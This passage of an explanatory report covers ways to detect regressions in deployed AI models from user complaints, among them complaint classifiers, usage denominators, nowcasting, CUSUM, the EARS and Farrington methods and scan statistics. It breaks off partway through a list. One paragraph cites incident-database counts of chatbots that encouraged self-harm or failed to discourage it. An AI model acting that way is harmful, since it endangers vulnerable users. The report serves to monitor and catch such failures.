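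The same arithmetic casts doubt on some of the WeChat results. The classifier labeled 10.9% of the messages to WeChat's workplace service as fault reports. If it wrongly accepted 8% of unrelated messages there too, the true share was below 4%, and most of the messages it labeled as fault reports were about something else. Jiang and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, which is a much easier mixture. Anyone who builds a classifier for a rare complaint needs to test it on messages in their natural proportions.

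Categories can also be too narrow. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), which sorts problems that users reported with language models, classifies 5.55% of them as software malfunctions and only 0.44% as loss of quality from quantization, a way of compressing a model. A developer who received 1,000 reports a day in those proportions would get about four in the quantization category, too few to show a modest rise quickly.

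Categories can also become outdated. Jiang and colleagues compared feedback on eight versions of each WeChat service and found that the mix of topics hardly changed, so a classifier trained on old messages should work on new ones. However, their measure compared whole collections of about 10,000 messages and could easily miss a small new topic, which is how an unfamiliar kind of AI failure would first appear. If a developer sorts complaints with its own newest model, an update could also change the sorting on the same day that it changes the product. It would be safer to keep the classifier fixed and, when it has to change, to run the new version on old messages and recalculate the baseline.

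### What user feedback reveals that language models miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives developers a reason not to count only the complaints that a language model judges to be justified. The researchers started with answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert errors of four kinds, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. The model reversed a cause and its effect, deleted a crucial detail, swapped one name for another, or inverted a logical condition. Another model then tried to improve each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without.

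The complaints helped considerably. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors without them and 77.9% with them, and a larger model went from 86.3% to 95.6%. When the researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the small model improved from 26% to 53% and the larger one from 70% to 89%.

They then selected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two versions was better, without showing it the complaint. With the artificial errors, Gemini chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when the small model had written both versions and in 54.6% when the larger one had. For real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The remaining cases include ties, so Gemini did not prefer the uncorrected answer in all of them.

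The results with artificial errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. In the real conversations, a model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and people who checked its decisions agreed with it only a little more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the real conversations and 0.81 for the artificial errors. Newer models may judge better.

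*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) argues that user feedback is too noisy to be a good training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that biased judges have hidden its value, but they accept that many complaints are matters of taste. A model that screened their real examples judged that only 47.9% contained feedback that would apply to every user who asked the same question. The rest were more like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then complaining that it was not vegan.

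Monitoring can work even if some complaints are wrong, because a steady stream of complaints about personal preferences becomes part of the baseline. A developer that discarded every complaint a model could not confirm would probably lose many complaints about faults its automated tests had also missed. The developer can avoid this by using the model to sort complaints by subject instead.

### Why a count needs a denominator

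Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day and gets 40 reports of a certain fault. After an advertising campaign, it has two million conversations and gets 80 reports. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate is still 40 per million, so there is no reason to think the model has changed. If usage instead fell to half a million conversations and the chatbot still got 40 reports, the rate would double to 80 per million.

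The usual solution is to adjust the baseline by multiplying the normal rate by the day's usage. This gives an expected count, here 80, which the developer compares with the actual count. This is better than plotting the rate alone, because the rate varies much more from day to day when there are few conversations.

The developer still has to choose what to count as usage. If people start using a coding assistant for longer tasks, more can go wrong in each session, so complaints per session could rise while complaints per message stay level. For a fault in one feature, the best denominator is the number of people who used that feature. New customers may also complain more or less than old ones, and no single denominator corrects for that.

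New York's health department did not know how many people were at risk of falling ill on a given day, so it used other emergency visits as the denominator. It calculated the ratio of one type of visit, such as respiratory visits, to all other visits over the last one to three days, and compared this with the ratio over a two-week baseline. Using a ratio helped when data were missing. On a typical day 95% of hospitals sent their files in time, but only 63% did on the day an email system serving 11 public hospitals failed. A raw count would have dropped sharply that day, while the ratio would have changed much less.

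Drug regulators have a similar problem, since they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people take each drug. One common method is to calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports about one drug that mention a certain reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed that a reaction deserves attention if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

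An outside researcher could use the same method on posts about a chatbot, because it does not require the company's usage figures. If 40 of 2,000 complaints mentioned forgotten instructions before an update and 120 of 3,000 did afterward, the share would have risen from 2% to 4%, a ratio of 2. The method fails when an update increases complaints in every category by the same proportion, because each category's share stays the same. It can also raise an alert about one category only because complaints in another have fallen.

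A poor denominator can introduce its own errors. Abraham and colleagues had no count of how many people used deepfake software, so they estimated it from the number of users who had bookmarked eight such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but when they adjusted for this estimate and for public attention, the increase began in March 2022. The earlier date may be correct, but it depends on how well bookmarks reflect actual use of the software.

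### Under-reporting, repetition and publicity

Most people who experience a problem never report it. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug-safety reporting and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

A low reporting rate does not distort the trend if it stays constant, but it makes small faults harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 users a day in a category that normally gets 40 reports a day. If 6% of those users complain, as in the median drug study, the count rises to 100. If only 0.6% do, which is how often the Google developers rated an answer, it rises to 46, well within normal variation. Harms that users never report do not appear in the count.

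A change in the share of people who report is more dangerous, because it looks just like a change in the model. A company can cause such a change by making its feedback button easier to find, or by asking for more reports, as OpenAI's Codex team did. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard that encourages people to submit more incidents. This improves its coverage but makes its counts harder to compare from year to year.

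Users' expectations can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that if each new model raises people's standards, they will judge an unchanged older model more harshly. This should usually cause a gradual rise in complaints, while most regressions cause a jump soon after an update. But a competitor's impressive release could also cause a jump by raising expectations within days. One way to check would be to ask new raters to score a fixed set of old answers, since any fall in scores would have to come from the raters.

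Repeated reports are easier to handle. A developer can count each user once per category per day, and link a support ticket to a feedback message from the same account. The counting rule matters more for incident databases, where one entry may describe a single person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated that these described two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has yet to solve the problem of whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many.

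Coordinated complaints are difficult to count because the people complaining may have a real grievance. A developer could group messages with nearly identical wording and count each group once, but this would also discard reports from people who were harmed and copied a template from a forum. It seems better to keep two counts, one with these groups and one without, and compare them with ratings from a random sample of users surveyed by the developer. A campaign would raise the number of complaints much more than it changed the ratings in the sample.

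Publicity has the same effect without anyone organizing it. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States one to two weeks before the official figures came out. Google's engineers had selected the search terms from 50 million candidates because their use had tracked past flu seasons. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, the system predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded.

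Heavy news coverage of flu was one possible cause, since healthy people search for symptoms they have read about. Lazer and colleagues also blamed Google's changes to its own search engine, which suggested health-related searches to more users. Simple projections from the CDC's two-week-old figures were more accurate than Flu Trends, but combining the two worked better than either alone. User reports about AI could likewise serve as an early but unreliable measure that a developer regularly corrects against a slower and better one.

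Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effect of publicity from their deepfake data by including the number of Google searches for "deepfake" in their statistical model. But a serious incident also causes people to search. If a harmful change in an AI model makes the news, correcting for news coverage could remove part of the rise in reports that the detector is meant to detect.

### Correcting for late reports

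If a user notices a fault on Monday and reports it on Wednesday, the report should count toward Monday. The most recent days therefore look better than they were, because some of their reports have not arrived yet. Nowcasting estimates the final counts for those days.

The analyst uses older reports to measure how long people usually take to report a problem. Suppose half of all reports arrive on the day of the problem and 80% by the end of the next day. If 30 reports about Monday have arrived by Monday night, the estimated total for Monday is 30 divided by 0.5, or 60. If 50 have arrived by Tuesday night, the estimate becomes 50 divided by 0.8, or about 63.

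The early estimate is less certain than a complete count. If reports are independent, a complete count of 60 has a standard deviation of about 8. The 30 reports on Monday night have a standard deviation of about 5.5, and doubling the count doubles this to 11. A detector that treats the estimates as complete counts will therefore raise too many false alarms.

Nowcasting also assumes that people will take as long to report as they did before. A news story could prompt many users to complain at once about things that happened over several weeks, and the correction would overestimate the problem because people were reporting faster. Feedback buttons largely avoid this because the software records when the conversation took place. If a post only mentions trouble "lately", the analyst has to guess the date.

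When records are delayed by months, nowcasting is of little use for detecting a regression. Laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents could produce records sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But these rules cover only serious incidents, and most regressions would not qualify.

### A comparison with mandatory reports: self-driving cars

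Reports about AI can rarely be checked against a more complete record, but self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies testing them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report how many miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, based on 565 media reports.

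From January 2019, when the two sources began to overlap, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting did not explain the weak correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the results was statistically significant.

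They also tested whether the database could at least show what stage the problem had reached. They defined six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to a problem that is rare and under control, and applied the same rules to both sources. The sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.062).

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months and the rules put each of those months in a phase that never occurred in the state's records. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is a little better than the overall figure, but still poor. These counts rely on the study's total of 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74.

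A method for finding lasting changes in the average did no better. It found three in the database and five in the collision records, and only two of the dates matched. The changes it found only in the collision records were in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers think these probably reflect the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a self-driving taxi company.

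Dividing incident counts by recorded mileage changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database because journalists do not report every minor collision, and the database also included crashes outside California and incidents with Teslas, whose human drivers were supposed to be supervising. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the database by reading the reports themselves. They identified the start of Waymo's testing, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023 from the reports alone, but they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a strong test.

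The result is a good reason not to use news-based databases to detect regressions. It applies less to the feedback developers receive directly, which is much more plentiful and does not depend on whether a journalist finds the event interesting.

### Detecting faults in large online services

Some large Chinese internet companies have built detectors that use direct feedback, and their results are much better. *iFeedback* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, used on its online services. The system tracked how often each combination of words, such as "save" and "video", appeared in users' messages. A classifier compared recent counts with longer-term ones to find unusual periods, and the system then grouped the messages from those periods into separate problems. According to later work by researchers at ByteDance, 76.2% of iFeedback's alerts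 were correct and it found 93.2% of the faults in its evaluation.

The ByteDance researchers built a system called SkyNet to reduce the number of false alarms. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Issue Detection for Large-Scale Online Service Systems Using Multi-Channel Data*, tested it on ten months of past data from a video-sharing platform, a video editor and a camera app. SkyNet has three parts:

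- A classifier sorts messages into known types of complaint, 360 of them for the video platform. A second model predicts the normal number of each type for that time, and SkyNet raises an alert when the actual number is too high.
- Every half hour or so, the system groups complaints that fit no known type. It raises an alert if a group has more than ten messages and is more than five times the average size.
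- When someone posts a complaint on social media, SkyNet searches for similar messages in the company's own feedback. It raises an alert if there are more than three times as many as usual in the past hour or day, subject to a small minimum.

SkyNet raised 2,790 alerts, and the company's staff confirmed that 93.0% of them reflected real problems. It found 58 of the 62 severe faults on record. The first part alone found only 33 of these, because many severe faults were of a kind nobody had seen before. Grouping the unfamiliar complaints brought the total to 52, and the social media posts added six more. A developer who monitored only a fixed list of complaint categories could expect to miss many of the worst regressions.

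The company would have received around nine alerts a day, most of them about minor problems. Only about one in 48 revealed a severe fault. The researchers measured how many faults the system found and how many alerts were correct, but not how much time it would have saved.

SkyNet missed three of the severe faults because they caused only a small rise in complaints. One occurred in an A/B test, so few people had the faulty version. The researchers believe they would have caught it if they had divided the complaints by the number of people with access to the feature. Relying on the raw number of complaints is a serious weakness for AI developers, who often release an update to a small group first so that they can stop it before it reaches everyone.

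The number of complaints is also an imperfect guide to how serious a fault is. Jiang and colleagues examined 509 user-reported faults at WeChat and found that severe ones usually drew more messages, but one fault in the second-highest of five severity levels drew only 15, while one in the lowest drew 10,500. Angry or long messages did not reliably indicate a severe fault either.

These systems probably had an easier task than a detector for AI regressions would have. A user whose video will not upload knows that something is broken, and an engineer can usually confirm it. A user who thinks a chatbot has become less careful may be right, but neither the user nor an engineer can tell from one conversation. An AI developer should therefore expect fewer than 93% of its alerts, the share ByteDance achieved, to lead to a confirmed fault.

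## Detectors for change over time: control charts, CUSUM and regression baselines

Once a developer has sorted complaints by category and day, they have to decide how large a rise deserves an investigation. Health departments use a few standard detectors for the first step of this decision. The detectors differ mainly in how they use past counts, and this largely determines which rises they miss.

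### A threshold on today's count

The simplest detector compares today's count with a fixed limit. Suppose a complaint category averages 200 reports a day with a standard deviation of 20, and the developer sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 260. If the counts follow a normal distribution and the model hasn't changed, the detector will raise a false alarm about once every 740 days.

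A limit like this is good at catching large jumps. If an update raises the average to 300, the chance of an alert on the first day is about 98%. If it raises the average to only 230, the chance is about 7% a day, and the alert takes 15 days on average. The detector checks each day separately, so ten days in a row near 230 don't affect whether it alerts on the eleventh.

Engineers call this a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who devised it to check manufactured goods. It requires a reliable average and standard deviation, which a developer does not have for a new product or a new kind of complaint.

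### The EARS methods

US health departments had a similar problem in 2001. Most detectors needed at least five years of records, but after the anthrax letters that autumn, officials wanted one they could use immediately. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) describes three methods from the CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) that need little more than a week of counts. In the table, Y(t) is the count on day t.

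| Method | Baseline | Calculation | Alert when |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The last 7 days (t−7 to t−1) | C1(t) = (Y(t) − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation | C1(t) > 3 |
| C2 | 7 days, leaving out the last two (t−9 to t−3) | C2(t) = (Y(t) − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation | C2(t) > 3 |
| C3 | As for C2 | C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1) | C3(t) > 2 |

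C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline. C3 subtracts 1 from each of the last three C2 values and adds the results, which gives it a short memory. If C2 were 1.8 on three days in a row, C3 would be 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 and would raise an alert, even though no day's value came close to C2's own limit.

According to *Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings* (Burkom, Elbert and colleagues, 2014), C2 was the most widely used alerting method in disease surveillance worldwide. But seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the seven counts are close together, the limit will be too low and an ordinary day can exceed it. With independent, normally distributed counts, C1 exceeds 3 on about 1.6% of days, or about one false alarm every two months. A fixed limit at three known standard deviations would cause one every two years.

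The false alarm rate also varies between series. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, simulated 12 kinds of series and adjusted each detector to give one false alarm every 100 days. For C1, they had to set the limit anywhere from 2.7 to 8.2, depending on the series. A developer who used the standard limit of 3 for every complaint category would get far more false alarms in some categories than in others. Some health departments have lengthened the baseline to 28 days, which makes the alerts more stable.

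### Why C2 leaves out the last two days

Complaints can rise gradually if a developer releases an update to more users each day, or if people take a while to notice a fault. The first days of the rise then become part of the baseline for later days.

Suppose a category gets 180, 216, 204, 186, 218, 192 and 204 reports in a normal week, an average of 200 a day. The count then rises by 14 a day, starting from 212 on day 8.

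| Day | Reports | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 11 | 254 | 2.3 | **4.1** |
| 12 | 268 | 2.2 | **4.4** |

On day 11, C1's baseline runs from day 4 to day 10 and includes three days of the rise. Those days increase the baseline's average to 211 and its standard deviation to 19, so a count of 254 does not look unusual. C2's baseline ends on day 8 and includes only one day of the rise, so C2 raises an alert. C1's value keeps falling even though complaints are still increasing.

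C2 also has limited time to catch a gradual rise. If the count grows by the same amount every day, the rise eventually fills the whole baseline. Ignoring random variation, C1 then settles at 1.85 and C2 at 2.78, both below the limit of 3. A steeper rise does not help, because it increases the baseline's standard deviation in the same proportion. C3 settles at 5.3 and continues to raise alerts.

### CUSUM: adding up small excesses

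In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a detector that accumulates evidence from one day to the next. It starts by converting each count into a number of standard deviations above or below the expected count:

z(t) = (Y(t) − expected count) / standard deviation

It then updates a running sum, S, which starts at zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alert when S(t) > h

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. When nothing has changed, z averages zero, so the sum tends to fall by k a day. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not build up a deficit that a later rise would first have to cancel out. When the average count rises by more than k standard deviations, the sum tends to grow.

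Developers usually set k to half the rise they want to detect quickly. For a rise from 200 to 230 with a standard deviation of 20, the shift is 1.5 standard deviations and k is 0.75. Fricker and colleagues explain that a smaller k can slow detection. If k were zero, even a trivial rise would eventually cause an alert, so h would have to be much higher to prevent false alarms. The detector would then take longer to find the rise that matters.

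The threshold h controls the false alarm rate. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows that h = 3.5 gives one false alarm in about 1,000 days here. Raising h to 4.5 would reduce the rate to one in about 4,400 days and delay the detection of a real rise by only 1.3 days.

In the following invented series, a regression raises the average from 200 to 230 on day 5.

| Day | Reports | z | S: yesterday's sum + z − 0.75, or 0 if negative |
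|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 218 | 0.90 | 0 + 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 204 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 188 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 224 | 1.20 | 0 + 1.20 − 0.75 = 0.45 |
| 6 | 240 | 2.00 | 0.45 + 2.00 − 0.75 = 1.70 |
| 7 | 216 | 0.80 | 1.70 + 0.80 − 0.75 = 1.75 |
| 8 | 238 | 1.90 | 1.75 + 1.90 − 0.75 = 2.90 |
| 9 | 226 | 1.30 | 2.90 + 1.30 − 0.75 = 3.45 |
| 10 | 236 | 1.80 | 3.45 + 1.80 − 0.75 = 4.50: **alert** |

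The simple threshold of 260 raises no alert on these days, since the highest count is 240. CUSUM raises one on the sixth day of the regression. On average, CUSUM would take about five days to detect a rise of this size, compared with 15 for the simple threshold, and would cause slightly fewer false alarms.

An engineer can also use the sum to estimate when the problem began. It was last at zero on day 4, so the problem most likely began on day 5, and the engineer could look for a release or configuration change on that date.

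The disadvantage of CUSUM is that it also accumulates errors in the baseline. If the true average is 210 and the developer believes it is 200, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 1,000 days to 56. With the simple threshold, it falls less, from 740 days to about 160.

A single extraordinary day can also keep the sum high for days. Suppose a viral post brings 400 reports in a day. The sum jumps to 9.25 and takes eight ordinary days to fall back below 3.5. Burkom and colleagues therefore reset the sum to half the threshold after each alert, so that it can quickly raise another alert if the problem is real.

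### Baselines that allow for weekdays, seasons and trends

So far, the expected count has been the same every day. Suppose instead that complaints about a coding assistant average 220 on weekdays and 150 at weekends. C1 treats this regular pattern as random variation, which raises its limit above 300. Complaints could double on a Saturday, from 150 to 300, without triggering an alert.

One solution is to compare weekdays only with other weekdays, and weekends only with weekends, as the CDC did in a modified version of C2. Dividing reports by total usage may not remove the weekly pattern. Zhou, Burkom and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Regression Models with Adaptive Control-chart Algorithms for Aberration Detection*, examined visits for stomach and bowel illness at 59 US veterans' facilities. These visits averaged more than 13 on weekdays and fewer than four at weekends and on holidays.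 But their share of all visits was higher at weekends, at over 3%, than on weekdays, at under 1.5%. The people who use an AI system at weekends may likewise differ from weekday users in how often they complain.

A more flexible solution is a regression model, a statistical formula fitted to past data. (The name has nothing to do with regressions in software.) Fricker and colleagues used this one:

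expected count = starting level + daily trend × day number + weekday effect

Each day, the program fits the regression to the last 56 days of counts, forecasts today's count and subtracts the forecast from the actual count. It divides this difference, the forecast error, by its standard deviation and uses the result as z in the CUSUM formula. The forecast error includes uncertainty in the forecast itself, which a longer baseline reduces. With a straight-line trend and no weekday effects, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 31% larger than that of the daily counts for a seven-day baseline, but only 4% larger for a 56-day baseline.

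Many European public health institutes use a model that Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 and Angela Noufaily and colleagues later improved. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes the improved version, which normally works with weekly counts:

1. It fits a model with a trend and a seasonal pattern to several years of data, leaving out the most recent 26 weeks. The model also estimates how much larger the variance is than the mean.
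2. It finds past weeks with unusually high counts, gives them less weight and fits the model again, so that old outbreaks do not raise the baseline.
3. It forecasts this week's count and calculates an upper limit that allows for overdispersion.
4. It raises an alert if the actual count is above the limit.

England's version calculates a score by subtracting the expected count from the actual count, then dividing by the difference between the upper limit and the expected count. A score of 1 or more is an alert. If the expected count is 200 and the limit is 280, a count of 290 scores 90/80, or about 1.1. A count of 230 scores about 0.4, however many weeks in a row it occurs, because the Farrington method also doesn't accumulate excesses from week to week. Using CUSUM on the forecast errors combines the advantages of both methods.

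Few AI products have five years of comparable data. England's health agency had the same difficulty with COVID-19. In *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to daily counts in 316 local areas. They replaced the seasonal pattern with weekday effects and fitted the model to 42 days of data, from 56 to 15 days earlier. An area got a red rating if cases exceeded the upper limit on at least two of the last 14 days, or were higher than expected on at least 12 of them.

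The 12-day rule is a simple way to detect a small, lasting rise. If the forecasts are accurate and the days are independent, an unchanged series will meet it in about 0.6% of two-week periods. After a rise from 200 to 230, with a variance four times the mean, the chance of meeting it would be about 60%.

The English team at first adjusted the expected number of cases for the number of tests, much as a developer might adjust complaints for usage. In March 2021, schools began testing large numbers of pupils, which lowered the share of positive tests. About a week later, the number of tests dropped, the share rose again, and many more areas turned red. The team removed the adjustment. A developer could have the same problem if a promotion briefly attracted many casual users who rarely complain.

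### The shortest achievable delay

The best possible detector still needs time, because each day's count provides only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose that a regression raises the average from 200 to 230, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which reports arrive independently and the variance equals the mean. For any count Y, it is possible to calculate how many times more likely that count is with an average of 230 than with an average of 200. The natural logarithm of this ratio measures the day's evidence:

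evidence = Y × log(230/200) − 30

A day with 200 reports gives −2.05, and a day with 230 gives +2.15. The general form of CUSUM adds up this evidence instead of z − k. After the change, the sum grows by an average of 2.15 a day. Statisticians call this average the information in each day's count, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The threshold depends on how rare the developer wants false alarms to be. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, because results that make it large are correspondingly rare. The chance that a ratio started on any given day will ever reach 1,000 is therefore at most one in 1,000. A new run of evidence can begin each day, so a detector that alerts at a ratio of 1,000 will raise a false alarm at most once every 1,000 days on average. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives the general result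 that with a threshold of h on the summed evidence, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h. A threshold of h = log 1,000 = 6.9 is therefore enough for an average of at least 1,000 days.

If the sum has to reach 6.9 and grows by 2.15 a day, it takes about three days. This gives a general rule:

shortest average delay ≈ log(average time to a false alarm) / information per day

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no detector can catch a change much faster than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly the best detector at any false alarm rate, provided that the counts before and after the change follow known distributions. Both results use Lorden's definition of delay, which assumes that the data before the change help the detector as little as possible. For CUSUM, this means that the sum is at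 zero when the regression begins.

Overdispersion makes the delay much longer. If the variance is four times the mean, each day carries about a quarter as much information. The table compares delays with and without overdispersion for a rise from 200 to 230 and one false alarm per 1,000 days. The last two rows are approximate calculations for actual detectors.

| | Variance equal to the mean | Variance four times the mean |
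|---|---|---|
| Information per day | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| Delay according to the rule | 3 days | 13 days |
| CUSUM | 3 days | 9–10 days |
| Simple threshold | About 6 days | More than a month |

CUSUM beats the rule in the second column because the rule becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. A threshold of 6.9 is stricter than necessary here and would give one false alarm in about 6,000 days. Lowering it to allow one false alarm in 1,000 days shortens the delay to nine or ten days.

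Under this rule, reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 days to one in 10,000 adds about one day in the first column and four in the second. A developer who did this for each of 100 complaint categories would get one false alarm every 100 days across all of them. Small rises take much longer to detect. Information is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise from 200 to 215 takes about four times as long to find as a rise to 230. For the smaller rise, the rule gives a delay of 13 days in the first column and 50 in the second.

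With CUSUM, a developer who ignores overdispersion and sets the threshold for Poisson counts would get false alarms instead of delay, one every two or three weeks in the second column. A ratio of four is high for health data. Noufaily and colleagues used it for only three of their 16 kinds of simulated series, and ten had no overdispersion. The ratio for user complaints is unknown but probably well above 1, since a news story or an outage can prompt many people to complain on the same day.

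### When a regression becomes part of its own baseline

These delays assume that the expected count stays at 200. Most detectors keep updating it, so a lasting regression gradually raises the baseline until the higher number of complaints looks normal. The next table shows how much of a lasting rise of 30 reports a day still appears as a difference between the actual and expected counts. It leaves out random variation, and the two 56-day baselines run up to the previous day.

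| Baseline | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: last 7 days | 30 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2: 7 days, with a two-day gap | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the last 56 days | 30 | 28 | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Straight line fitted to the last 56 days | 30 | 22 | 16 | 5 | −8 |

The straight-line baseline adapts quickly because it fits the sudden rise in complaints as the start of an upward trend. After about 19 days it forecasts more complaints than the developer is getting, so the harmful change starts to look like an improvement.

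This can prevent CUSUM from ever detecting the change. If the variance is four times the mean, CUSUM raises an alert when its sum reaches about 4.8. The sum would reach that in nine or ten days with a fixed baseline, but with the fitted straight line it would reach only a little over 2 on average before starting to fall, so CUSUM would probably miss the regression.

A longer gap solves the problem but makes the forecasts less accurate. If the baseline ended 15 days earlier, as it did in England's COVID-19 system, the whole rise would stay visible for 15 days, long enough for CUSUM to detect it in most cases. However, Simms and colleagues found that the typical error was about 40 cases a day for forecasts one day ahead and 103 for forecasts 14 days ahead, when areas averaged 216 cases a day.

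The Farrington method gives less weight to unusually high counts. This helps with short outbreaks, but not with a regression that lasts for most of the baseline period, because high counts are then usual. High counts left in the baseline can also hide a later, smaller event. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* shows C1's limit during a 2011 German salmonella outbreak from contaminated sprouts. Just after the outbreak, the limit was so high that C1 would have missed a smaller one. An AI developer that has fixed a regression should therefore remove the affected days from the baseline.

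Because the release date is known, a developer could also stop updating the baseline before each release. But if the baseline never changes, a harmless change that increases reports, such as a more visible feedback button, will cause constant alerts. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes this kind of change detection for deployed language models and warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate for AI agents that learn or face changing inputs. A detector that uses only the counts cannot distinguish a harmless rise from a lasting regression, so a person has to decide when to accept a new level as normal.

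### Detectors that work on text

Daily counts leave out most of what users write. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed detectors that look for changes in the text itself and still control the average run length. Each detector starts with a small collection of texts from the normal period; 30 were enough in the paper's tests. Before each new text arrives, the detector uses earlier ones to guess what may have changed, for example that more restaurant reviews now mention the atmosphere. It then scores the new text for that feature and subtracts the average score of the normal texts.

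The result, r(t), works like the return on a bet. If nothing has changed, it averages about zero, so even a clever series of guesses cannot be expected to win. If the guess is right, returns tend to be positive and the detector's winnings, M, grow:

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + λ × r(t))

Here λ is a small constant that limits the size of each bet. If an alert is raised when M reaches 1,000, false alarms are on average about 1,000 or more texts apart. The set of normal texts is fixed, so a lasting change cannot contaminate it.

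The researchers tested the method on a real update to an AI system that drafts notes of medical visits at the University of California, San Francisco. They used the rheumatology department's drafts and the doctors' edits to them from the 60 days before and after the update. Detectors that learned what to measure found the change substantially faster than detectors with a measure chosen in advance.

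One version used a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the text, and these helped show what had changed. After the update, doctors had to reorganize the notes or delete unnecessary material less often, and many of the rheumatologists said the notes had improved. The alert had correctly flagged a change that was an improvement. A detector that responds to any difference in the text will find improvements as well as regressions, so someone has to read the examples to tell which it has found.

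## Scan statistics: finding which users are affected

CUSUM and similar detectors check one series of counts at a time, so they can miss a regression that affects only a small group of users. Suppose a coding assistant gets 1,000 complaints in a day, about the usual number. Based on the past few weeks, 20 should come from people who use it in Korean, but 40 do. If reports arrive independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 32, so 20 extra complaints would not stand out. The Korean count has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so the same increase is more than four standard deviations.

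The developer usually does not know in advance which group to look at, and checking every group separately causes false alarms. A group that averages 20 complaints a day will reach 40 by chance about once in 20,000 days. A developer who checked 1,000 such groups would therefore see one reach 40 about every 20 days, even if the model never changed. A scan statistic avoids this problem by treating the whole search as a single test.

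### Kulldorff's method

The version that health departments use most comes from the statistician Martin Kulldorff, who published it in 2001. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017), a review of detection methods, credits its popularity to SaTScan, a free program that runs it. The search has five steps:

1. List the candidates. Each one combines a group with a time window that ends today. In a city, the groups are usually circles of neighboring areas, and the windows might cover the last day, the last two days and so on up to a week.
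2. Calculate a score for each candidate that measures how far its count exceeds the expected count.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score.
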